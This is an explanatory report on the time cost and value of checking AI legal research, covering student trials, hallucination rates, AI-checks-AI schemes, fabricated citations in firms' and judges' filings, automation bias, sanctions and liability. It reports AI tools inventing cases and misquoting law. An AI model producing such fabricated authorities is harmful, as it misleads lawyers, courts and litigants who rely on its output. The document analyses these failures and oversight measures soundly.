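An AI summary of a 30-page claim saves the defendant's solicitor time only if she can check it faster than she could read the claim. In controlled trials, law students have usually finished legal work sooner with AI, even after some checking. But the trials mostly gave the students the law they needed, so the measured savings don't include the time it would take to find what a tool has missed.

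### Trials with law students

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has helped run several of these trials. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which 59 law students completed four tasks. Each student did two with GPT-4, then the most advanced general AI model available, and two without AI. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

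| Task | What the students received | Change in time with AI | Change in grade (4.0 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to start a federal lawsuit | The elements of each legal claim | −24.1% | +0.17 |
| Contract with a house painter | The main terms | −32.1% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | No statutes, so they had to find the law | −21.1% | +0.07 |
| Memo advising a client on a product warning | Four cases | −11.8% | −0.07 |

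The students timed themselves. The researchers told them to stop once they would be comfortable giving the work to a supervising lawyer whose client wanted a small bill. The times therefore include any checking the students chose to do, but not the supervisor's check.

Of the four tasks, the client memo is the most similar to the solicitor's advice on the lease, and AI saved the least time on it, 11.8 per cent. The same saving on her eight hours of work would be about 57 minutes.

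Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. Productivity rose by 50 to 130 per cent in five of the six tasks. A rise of 100 per cent would halve the time needed for work of the same quality.

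Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reported that Vincent AI also made the students' work clearer, better organised and more professional, but hardly more accurate, and less accurate in one task. A supervisor would receive better-looking work that was little more likely to be right. Law firms and law schools funded the research by Schwarcz and colleagues, and the makers of both tools gave the students free access.

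Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues published a third trial in April 2026 that bears more directly on checking. About 100 students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo explaining an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Schwarcz said on the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the researchers had told this group to read the sources and check the AI's output against them. The Gemini group's memos were 50 to 70 per cent better than the others', and the group finished sooner, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*.

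The researchers then took the AI away and asked everyone to apply the rule to new facts. They expected the students who had used AI to do worse, but those students did better. This suggests that a lawyer who starts from an AI draft and checks it against the sources can understand the law well enough to give her own reasons, which is encouraging for answerability. But the five sources contained all the relevant law, so the students didn't have to consider whether a source was missing.

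In the last stage, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with AI, and some of the strongest memos got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students deferred to the AI and overlooked small changes that made their writing less precise. Even checking a reworded version of one's own text seems to take more time and attention than a writer might expect.

### Reviewing debt cases in Los Angeles

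The trial that measured checking most directly concerned default judgments, which courts give against people who don't respond to a claim. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for such judgments in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 per cent awarded too much and 32 per cent needed corrections before judgment.

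The researchers built a tool to help with this work. For each legal requirement, a language model picks out quotes and tables that seem relevant from the case file. Ordinary software then searches the file for each one and discards any it can't find. The model uses the rest to recommend a finding on whether the case meets the requirement, with links to the pages it relied on.

In a test of the tool, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each with or without it. They had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist of seven requirements. Students using the tool were 25.9 per cent faster per requirement on average, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. They saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, which implies a fall from about 49 seconds to 37, or from roughly five and three-quarter minutes per case to four and a quarter.

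These times cover the whole human review, including any checking of the tool's recommendations. At the speed reached with the tool, the judge in Vos's example could review 1,000 such cases in about 71 hours instead of 96. That is still nearly two weeks of work, and she has only one week. The tool shortened a real review, but signing without one would still take far less time.

The time saved depended on the kind of question. Students with the tool spent 34 per cent less time on the date of the last payment and whether the claim was brought within the time limit, and 30 per cent less on the balance owed. Both involve looking for facts in about 55 pages of documents. Students with the tool spent only 18 per cent less time deciding whether the documents proved every sale of the debt from the original lender to the company now suing, and that difference could be due to chance. Both groups caught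 half of the defects of this kind, though there were only six.

Another experiment suggests that the defendant's solicitor should have AI highlight her 30-page claim rather than summarise it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave some of 206 law students AI-highlighted legal complaints, and gave others AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30 per cent without reducing quality, but summaries improved neither speed nor quality, as Worledge and colleagues note. A careful reader of a summary has to go back to the original document, whereas a reader of highlighted text is already reading it.

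### How often the tools are wrong

The error rates of 17 and 33 per cent that Yuvaraj cited come from tests that Stanford researchers ran in 2024 on tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw, two large legal databases. Magesh, Surani and their co-authors (2025) published the results in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so the rates cover much more than invented cases.

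In July 2025, Vals AI, an independent company that evaluates AI models, put 200 legal research questions to several other legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Every AI system beat the lawyers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that the legal products were better than ChatGPT at citing sources.

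The market leaders were absent from that test, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, runs its own tests. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) described experienced attorneys reviewing the work of the company's tool on 50 complex tasks, but Alexander is the company's vice-president for AI reliability. Engadget found no independent audit of Google's or Anthropic's legal products comparable to the Stanford study.

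*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) has the most recent figures, taken from published scores up to October 2026. The best accuracy on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning questions, rose from about 64 per cent in early 2023 to 89 per cent. Scores are much lower on tests that pass an answer only if it meets every requirement. The best score on Legal Research Bench was 55 per cent, up from 48 per cent in July, and the best on Harvey's benchmark of longer legal tasks was 25 per cent, up from about 7 per cent in May.

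An answer can fail these tests because of one small omission, so some of the 45 per cent that fail may still be useful. In a separate evaluation of Harvey's benchmark, the best model met about 83 per cent of the individual requirements. If a task has 30 requirements, that model would miss about five, and the lawyer wouldn't know which five. Zhang and colleagues also report that no model fully completed any matter on a benchmark made by their employer, micro1.

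These overall scores don't separate invented authorities from misread or missing ones. Tools that retrieve their sources probably invent authorities less often than they misread or omit them. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, Vincent AI didn't increase the number of hallucinations. Tests that list what a good answer must contain count omissions as failures, but the totals don't show how many failures were omissions.

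### What each level of checking costs now

Checking that an authority exists now takes very little time. The solicitor could look up her twenty authorities by hand in twenty minutes, at a minute each. Software can search a case-law database for all of them in seconds, much as the Los Angeles tool searches a case file for its quotes. If the research tool links each citation to the full judgment, she can also confirm that the authority exists by clicking the link.

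Citation-checking software has to compare case names as well as reference numbers, because the invented *El Gendi* case in *Ayinde* would have passed a check of the number alone. The software also needs a complete database, or it will report real but obscure decisions as missing and someone will have to look for them by hand.

It is harder to say how much work links save when a solicitor checks that an authority supports the advice. They take her straight to the passage, but she still has to read around it, because an accurately quoted sentence might be the losing side's argument or a dissenting judge's opinion. *Is this Citation on Point?* found that software can help by sorting citations into easy and difficult ones. A lawyer still has to read the difficult ones.

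Applying the 26 per cent saving from the debt cases to case law is a guess, because judgments are harder to read than payment records. If the saving did carry over, the solicitor's five hours of reading would fall to about three hours and forty minutes, and a full check of her advice would take about five hours and forty minutes instead of seven hours. The tool would then save her about two hours and twenty minutes of the original eight hours instead of one hour, which would reduce Yuvaraj's paradox but not remove it.

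Links and citation checkers do little to show whether the advice is sound, because they start from the authorities the advice cites. Legal databases can flag an authority that a later court has expressly overruled, but all twenty cases will pass if the decision that changed the rule doesn't mention them. The solicitor still needs about two hours to repeat the search, which is now a larger share of the time a full check takes.

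### Using one AI system to check another

A second AI system could repeat the search for a few pence. Whether this works depends on how often it notices the first system's mistakes. If the first system makes an error with probability p, and the second misses such an error with probability m, then the share of answers with an undetected error is

p × m

Suppose the error rate p is 5 per cent and the second system misses a fifth of the errors. Only 1 per cent of answers then contain an undetected error, which looks like a large improvement for little effort.

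But m is the chance that the second system misses the errors the first system makes, and the two systems may share flaws. They may have learned the same outdated rule from the same websites, or may search the same incomplete database. Suppose half of the first system's errors come from shared flaws like these, so the second system always misses them, and it misses a fifth of the rest. Then m is 60 per cent, and 3 per cent of answers contain an undetected error. A firm that had tested the second system only on random errors would expect 1 per cent.

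*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a system in which a language model scores answers to legal questions for correctness and relevance, and humans review only those that don't score highly enough. Reviewing every answer took human experts three to four minutes per question, or just under eight hours in total. The researchers estimated that skipping the high-scoring answers would save about 30 per cent of that time.

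When humans did review the high-scoring answers, they gave them an average correctness score of 0.96 out of 1. If a firm relied on the system, nobody would see the remaining errors. The questions were also short, and checking a three-minute answer about a contract is very different from checking whether advice based on twenty cases has missed a decision.

A firm can reduce shared errors by using a different model with a different database, and by not showing it the first model's explanation. It could also ask the second model to argue the other side's case, which may lead it to different authorities. To test these steps and measure m for omissions, the firm could remove an important case from each of 50 sound advices and count how often the second model detects the omission.

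Mathematicians have a better kind of automatic check. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program can test each step by fixed rules, so the author's reliability doesn't matter. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes the same for law: a language model would suggest arguments and a program would reject any that failed a formal test. Because the program doesn't predict text, its errors would have little in common with the model's.

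This could work well for rules about dates and amounts. A program can reliably test whether a tenant gave six months' notice. But someone must first decide whether an email to the landlord's assistant counted as notice, and a program can't settle that by logic alone. Someone must also translate the law into the formal language and keep the translation up to date. If they encode a repealed rule, the program will approve arguments that depend on it. *Closing the Loop* relies on the fact that most statements mathematicians care about can be proved or disproved, but many legal questions can't be settled that way.

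### Finding a case and proving there isn't one

A tool is most valuable when its answer is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose the solicitor could spend two days looking for a precedent that clearly lets her client end the lease. If the tool finds one, she can read it in fifteen minutes. She should still look for later cases that limit it, but the tool has saved her most of the two days.

Now suppose the tool answers that no case prevents her client from ending the lease. She has no cited case to read, so she has to search for herself, and even a careful search that finds nothing doesn't prove the tool right.

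Such a search does make the answer more likely to be right. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a contrary case exists, and a two-hour search would find it 80 per cent of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance that she has missed one is

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2 per cent

A second search, equally good and fully independent, would take another two hours and reduce the risk to about 0.4 per cent. The first search removes nearly eight percentage points of risk and the second less than two, so each further search is worth less. At some point the solicitor has to stop and accept some risk, as lawyers did before AI.

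Answers to the same task can therefore take very different amounts of time to check. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people who work in public defence in the United States. The interviewees thought AI could help most with evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and less with legal research. If a tool finds the moment in 200 hours of police video when an officer contradicts his statement, the lawyer can watch it in a minute. If the tool reports that nothing in the video helps her client, she has to watch all 200 hours to check fully.

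In Los Angeles, even a negative answer, such as a finding that a document was missing, was fairly easy to check because all the evidence was in the case file. A reviewer who doubted the finding could read 55 pages. In legal research, the material a reviewer might need to search has no such limit. A court that wants checking to be easy could therefore start with decisions that depend on a short file and a fixed list of requirements.

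Neither a quote nor a longer search can settle whether a judgment or forecast is right. A legal expert interviewed by Yu and Talwalkar complained that a defence lawyer can cross-examine a human expert about a defendant's risk of reoffending, but not a score. Similarly, if a tool recommends which witness a judge should believe, she can check that it quoted both witnesses correctly, but she has to assess them herself to check its conclusion.

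### Whether checking pays

For much of the work in these trials, using AI and checking its output seems to take less time than working by hand. But the time saved is far less than the difference between two minutes and eight hours. *Parthenon Law* (2026) estimates that its system completes a legal matter in about ten minutes, roughly 70 times faster than a lawyer, who would take 12.6 hours on average. That comparison leaves out the review that the system's work still needs. If a lawyer spent six hours reviewing the draft, the work would be only about twice as fast.

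It is less certain that a firm gains by checking an answer instead of sending it out unchecked. The earlier calculation assumed that 5 per cent of answers contained a serious error, so a £1,200 check paid for itself if an error cost the firm at least £30,000. On Legal Research Bench, 45 per cent of the best system's answers failed in some way. If a quarter of those failures were serious, about 11 per cent of answers would contain a serious error, and the check would pay for itself if an error cost at least about £13,300. An error could cost that much in many ordinary commercial disputes, but not in a £1,500 claim.

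The calculation also assumed that a check catches 80 per cent of serious errors, but the Los Angeles trial suggests this may be much too high. Averaged across the seven requirements, the tool alone was right about 93 per cent of the time, and the students using it were right about 94 per cent of the time. The students caught most of the tool's mistakes but also made new ones, so their review removed only about 14 per cent of the errors, and even that difference could be due to chance. If a check of legal research did no better, an error would have to cost the firm about £76,000 for the check to be worth its price.

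A weak check can still be worth its cost if it is quick. In the debt cases, the students' review avoided about seven errors per 100 cases compared with using the tool alone. Each review took four and a quarter minutes, which costs about £14 at £200 an hour, so the review is worth paying for if the average error costs more than about £200. A wrong judgment for a debt can easily cost the defendant that much, although many of the errors were minor and the court bears none of the loss.

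The share of errors that a reviewer catches therefore matters as much as the time she takes. The trials measured that share for court files but not for legal research, and they used students and older models. An experienced solicitor might catch more omissions than a student, or might read less carefully because she trusts a familiar tool. Researchers could give the 50 advices with a case removed to experienced solicitors as well as to a second AI system. They would need to record how many omissions each solicitor finds, how long she takes and how many sound advices she wrongly changes.

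## Whether people who are told to check do so

Even an experienced solicitor catches errors only if she looks for them. Courts around the world have dealt with more than 2,000 cases in which it seems nobody looked closely enough, although confirming that a cited case exists usually takes about a minute.

### Counting invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about material that AI tools made up. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 entries on the list on 10 October 2026. Of these, 1,492 were American, including 885 for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers. When the worldwide total was nearly 2,000, Engadget reported more than 1,100 people representing themselves and more than 800 lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected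 and confirmed UK cases by late October.

Charlotin normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The list therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and fakes that a court noticed but didn't mention.

These counts can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many documents they file with help from AI. Vaquill found 361 American entries involving lawyers for 2026 so far. That would be about one in 280 if lawyers had made 100,000 such filings, or about one in 2,800 if they had made a million. An unchecked filing is also discovered only if the tool made a mistake. If a tool invents a case in 2 per cent of filings, there are about 50 unchecked filings for every one that contains a fake case.

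Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent misrepresented real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. Hardly any were relevant cases that the tool had left out. This breakdown partly reflects which kinds of error are easy to catch.

### Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the highest-earning law firms in the United States, could easily afford to check its work. But an emergency motion it filed in a New York bankruptcy court in April 2026, in a case about Prince Global Holdings, contained AI hallucinations.

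Sullivan & Cromwell already had rules that should have kept hallucinated material out of its court filing. In a letter to the judge on 18 April, the partner Andrew Dietderich wrote that the firm had comprehensive policies and training requirements (Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). But the firm hadn't followed its protocols or properly reviewed the citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Its standard review before filing also missed the errors (Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*).

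According to Legal Cheek, the motion cited a case that doesn't exist, and it also misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and misdescribed real authorities. Engadget reported 42 AI-generated fabrications. That figure may include other kinds of mistakes, because the schedule of errors that the firm sent the judge covered those too, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

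Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing law firm, found the errors. According to Above the Law (2026), Dietderich told the judge that he had learned of them about a week after the filing, only two days before he wrote. His firm then reread everything else it had filed in the case and reported no further errors that it blamed on AI.

Checking that the cases existed would have cost the firm almost nothing. If the motion cited 60 authorities, a first-year lawyer could have looked them all up in an hour. The firm pays its first-year lawyers $225,000, or about $112 an hour over a 2,000-hour year.

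Several layers of review can fail together if each reviewer relies on the others. If three people each independently catch 80 per cent of errors, fewer than 1 per cent get past all three, but 20 per cent do if the second and third assume that the first has checked and don't check themselves. Something like this happened to Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who found three cases with Google's Bard chatbot and passed them to his own lawyer. According to Charlotin's summary, none of the cases existed, and Cohen and his lawyer misunderstood which of them was supposed to check.

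### Fabrications in judges' orders

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew decisions that contained AI-generated errors. The first, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had refused on 30 June to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the company's lawyer sent him a list of errors. In a letter to Neals, Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Grassley (2025) described them as quotations the defendants denied making, quotations missing from the decisions cited and misstated case outcomes.

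Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, according to the ABA Journal. He wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without authorisation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) noted that this broke the chambers' own policy. Much as at Sullivan & Cromwell, a subordinate had ignored an existing rule.

The corrected opinion, issued in late August, reached the same result (Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*). Outsiders can't tell whether the errors had never mattered to the outcome or the judge found it hard to change a result already announced.

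On 20 July the other judge, Henry Wingate in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order listed 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case, quoted four phrases that aren't in the law and relied on statements from four people who don't appear in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later.

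Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and that his chambers had issued the draft by mistake before it had gone through several levels of review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". He now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printed copy of every case cited.

But Judge Wingate's corrected order still cited an appeal court decision that doesn't exist. The news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same month, yet Wingate incorporated the order into a later injunction. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Mississippi, set aside the injunction and gave the case to another judge. It did not sanction Wingate. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes the appeal judges as writing that the problem emerged at the oral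 argument before them.

The state's lawyers quickly noticed the wrong parties because they knew who was in the case, but they apparently missed the invented precedent, which they would have had to look up. An opponent's review is also one-sided. The plaintiffs had won the order, so they had little reason to search it for mistakes.

An appeal court can correct such errors only if someone appeals and the evidence survives. Wingate had removed the original order from public view, and the appeal court considered itself "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. A tenant without a lawyer would probably not have kept a copy.

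In the Californian case *Campos & Munoz*, by contrast, a lawyer cited several invented cases and the court included some of them in its decision, according to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq. Any checks by the court and the other side failed to prevent this. The firm's claim that the hallucination altered the law seems too strong, since a court that cites an invented case doesn't make it a precedent that other courts must follow. The greater danger is that a later lawyer finds the case in a genuine court document and takes that as proof that it exists.

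The problem has also occurred in an Oklahoma state court, where a judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two cases that don't exist (Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026)).

### How often people follow a machine that is wrong

Unlike court cases, experiments can show how often people accept bad advice from a machine, because researchers plant the errors themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, these students missed it 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges, which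 they knew were reliable, contradicted it.

The first of these mistakes resembles a solicitor overlooking a case because the tool didn't list it, and the second resembles a judge signing a draft that contradicts the file. But students in a simulator lose nothing by being wrong and have no professional training to rely on.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) then tested whether accountability helps. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Those who expected to justify something else, such as their speed, did not improve. This somewhat supports holding a named human accountable, as long as that person is accountable for getting the answer right. A court that evaluates its judges mainly by how many cases they close may end up with more mistakes.

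Legal training doesn't seem to make people immune to a suggested answer. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice to set the sentence a prosecutor demanded for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine gave an average sentence of about eight months, and those who rolled three gave about five. The study involved no computer, but if a number from dice can change a sentence by months, a number from a respected tool probably can too.

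*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against special deference to machines, but it doesn't show that people check either kind of advice. A judge who trusts a tool as much as a good colleague may still approve its mistakes.

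People also ignore correct advice from machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human. A judge who has once found an invented case in a tool's output might therefore reject its correct warning that a claim was filed too late. Teaching judges only to distrust AI could lead them to accept fewer of its mistakes but reject more of its correct answers.

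Making people think before they see the answer seems to work better. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that did this, for example by asking users for their own decision first. Users followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice only came with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, so a firm that lets its lawyers choose the software may well end up with a less effective design.

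### Why automation bias is hard to regulate

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14's mention of automation bias is the first mention of a cognitive bias in EU law. They find it odd that the Act mentions only this one, since overseers are also prone to others, including aversion to algorithms. The legislative history doesn't explain the choice.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the Act places the duty on the provider, when the deployer should bear it instead or as well. The bias occurs where the deployer uses the tool, and they point out that psychological research finds its causes include motivation and working conditions as well as software design. A provider can add a warning to the screen but has no control over conditions such as a judge's caseload.

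The duty is also hard to enforce, because someone would have to prove that automation bias had occurred. Suppose a judge approves a draft awarding £20,000 for a back injury. The claimant would have to show that the right figure was different and that the judge would have reached it without the draft. Many legal decisions have no agreed right answer, and nobody can observe what the judge would have done.

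A court could detect automation bias across many cases, though not in a single one. It could show judges the draft in a random half of 1,000 claims and, in a test on old files, include a few drafts with known errors. Laux and Ruschemeier's proposal is less demanding. They want the technical standards supporting the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias and to make both providers and deployers responsible. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias instead of only requiring awareness of it. Regulating it would require the kind of evidence such a test could provide.

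### How often judges and officials override a tool

How often people override tools varies widely. From 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that about 90 per cent of defendants would have been released without money bail if judges had followed the associated recommendations, but about 29 per cent were released that way at the first decision. In Catalonia, by contrast, the research group AlgorithmWatch reported that officials disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that assesses prisoners' risk, 3.2 per cent of the time.

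One possible explanation is that people avoid mistakes they will be blamed for. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may lose her job, even if the tool recommended release. An official who overrides a high risk score and turns out to be wrong has to explain the decision. If blame does influence these choices, a court could change how often its judges override a tool without changing the tool.

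Neither figure shows whether the overrides were improvements. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, came closer to testing this by randomizing whether a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail in each of nearly 1,900 criminal cases. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

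Risk scores are also a weak guide to Vos's 1,000 recommendations, because they save a judge little work. She still has to hear the case and write her order. When a tool supplies a finished judgment, she can accept it in seconds, but rejecting it may take her hours. Override rates for tools that draft judgments, including those in the Chinese and Brazilian courts that Vos mentioned, would test his forecast much better, especially if the courts also published how long judges spent on each draft.

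### Whether sanctions have made lawyers more careful

In June 2023, a New York judge imposed the first widely reported penalty, $5,000, in *Mata v. Avianca*. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that hope naive. Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026.

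Many more lawyers now use AI, so this rise doesn't prove that sanctions have failed. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 465 entries, roughly 2.2 times as many as 2025. In the 8am survey, the share of legal professionals using general AI tools at work also rose by a factor of about 2.2 in a year. On those figures, cases per user barely changed. But each user may now file far more AI-assisted documents, which would mean that lawyers had become more careful. Opponents and judges also look harder for fakes than they used to, which would raise the count even if lawyers behaved the same.

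Fines alone are probably too small to deter anyone. Vaquill found a financial award or penalty in only 158 of the 587 American entries for lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Suppose a lawyer saves 20 minutes, worth $100, by not looking up her citations. If 5 per cent of such filings contain an invented case and someone discovers half of them, her chance of being caught is 2.5 per cent. Her expected fine is then

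0.025 × (158 ÷ 587) × $3,000 ≈ $20

A few awards are much larger, up to $110,204, so the average is higher than the median. But even three times the median would add up to only about $60, less than the cheapest check costs.

Other consequences of getting caught matter more. Under the same assumptions, looking up the citations is worthwhile if getting caught costs the lawyer more than $4,000 in total. Days spent answering the court, a lost client and public embarrassment could easily add up to more than that. In June 2026 another federal appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. But Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 entries, about one in five.

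Courts have also said they would be more lenient with lawyers who quickly admit the error. This is sensible, because a false citation does less harm if somebody corrects it early. But leniency also slightly reduces the penalty for failing to check.

Sanctions probably do even less to deter litigants in person. Most will go to court only once, and many don't know that chatbots invent cases. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 in the United States who had received financial penalties, and more than half of those penalties were recent. Being caught doesn't always stop them from citing fake cases again. Charlotin's list includes a Wisconsin woman whose opponent pointed out that her cases didn't exist. She cited eight new ones in her reply, and the court couldn't find four of them.

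### Carelessness or economics

Most of the failures in the public record look more like carelessness than an inability to afford checking. Sullivan & Cromwell could have found its invented case for about $100. In November 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor, who had a public body behind her, turned out to have cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search (quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, 2026). She may not have thought of herself as using an AI tool, in which case she would not have considered the cost of checking one.

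There is some evidence on the other side. Stanford CIS (2025) analyzed 114 American cases involving lawyers, most of whom worked alone or in small firms. Such lawyers have fewer colleagues to check their work and may not subscribe to a good legal database. But many American lawyers work in small firms, so we would expect to see many of them even if money made no difference. Wingate mentioned his "very busy docket" but blamed the errors on a draft that skipped review, not on his workload.

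The two explanations also overlap. A lawyer who has looked up 200 citations and found them all genuine may stop looking because another check feels like a waste of time. This is close to what Vos predicted would happen once people trusted a machine, though from outside it looks careless. Lawyers may therefore need to be most deliberate about checking the tools they trust most. An Australian lawyer on Charlotin's list relied on a research tool built into his legal practice software without checking its output, and others on the list used products from established legal publishers.

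However, the record contains little evidence about the expensive checks in Vos's forecast. An opponent who notices that an important case is missing will normally cite it, and the court will treat the gap as an ordinary weakness in the argument. Lawyers could therefore stop checking for soundness altogether without adding any entries to Charlotin's list.

Carelessness is also the easier problem to fix. A firm could set up its filing system to block any document with a citation it can't find, so that nobody would have to remember to check.

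## Who pays when an unchecked answer is wrong

Software that blocks invented citations won't catch a wrong deadline. If nobody checks the deadline either, the prospect of paying for the mistake might still keep someone accountable, but how well that works depends on who relied on the AI.

Suppose a man buys a motorhome with a hidden defect and has a £40,000 claim against the dealer. English law generally gives him six years from delivery to sue for breach of contract. He discovers the defect two years after delivery, and an AI tool wrongly counts the six years from that day. He sues seven years after delivery, and the dealer defeats the claim because it is a year late.

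### A solicitor passed on the date

If a solicitor gave the buyer the tool's answer, he can sue her firm for negligence and breach of contract. A court would put a value on the chance of winning that he lost. If that chance was 70 per cent, he would get about £28,000.

The fullest guide to such claims is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026. Vos chaired the Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges and lawyers. The statement doesn't bind courts, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

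The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce concluded that England doesn't need a special liability law for AI (Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026)). Contracts will usually settle who bears a loss, and negligence law will usually apply where there is no contract. Nobody can sue an AI, because it isn't a legal person. For the same reason, an employer isn't automatically liable for an AI's mistakes as it is for an employee's, though it can be liable for an employee who misuses AI (Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026)).

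Professionals must use AI with reasonable care and skill. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the Taskforce thought courts would probably find a professional negligent if she didn't oversee a tool's output. She could also be liable for using a tool she hadn't investigated, for failing to explain to her client how it works, or for putting confidential information into an insecure system.

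Liability works well for the wrong date. The dealer's defence reveals the mistake, the loss is fairly easy to value, and the solicitor could have prevented it by checking the statute for ten minutes. At £200 an hour, that check costs about £33, while the expected loss from skipping it is £280 even if the tool gets only one date in 100 wrong.

It works less well if the tool leaves out a case that would have won the claim, because the buyer loses in court and may conclude that the law was against him. If only one in ten such clients discovers the mistake and recovers the money, the firm pays an average of £2,800 for an error that costs its client £28,000.

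The level of care the law expects could also fall if lawyers stop checking. Courts ask what a reasonable body of the profession would have done, and the answer changes over time (A&O Shearman's *AI liability*). If competent solicitors generally came to trust a tool's dates, a solicitor who did the same might not be negligent. The buyer would then get no compensation, because without fault, whoever suffers a loss generally has to bear it (Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms*).

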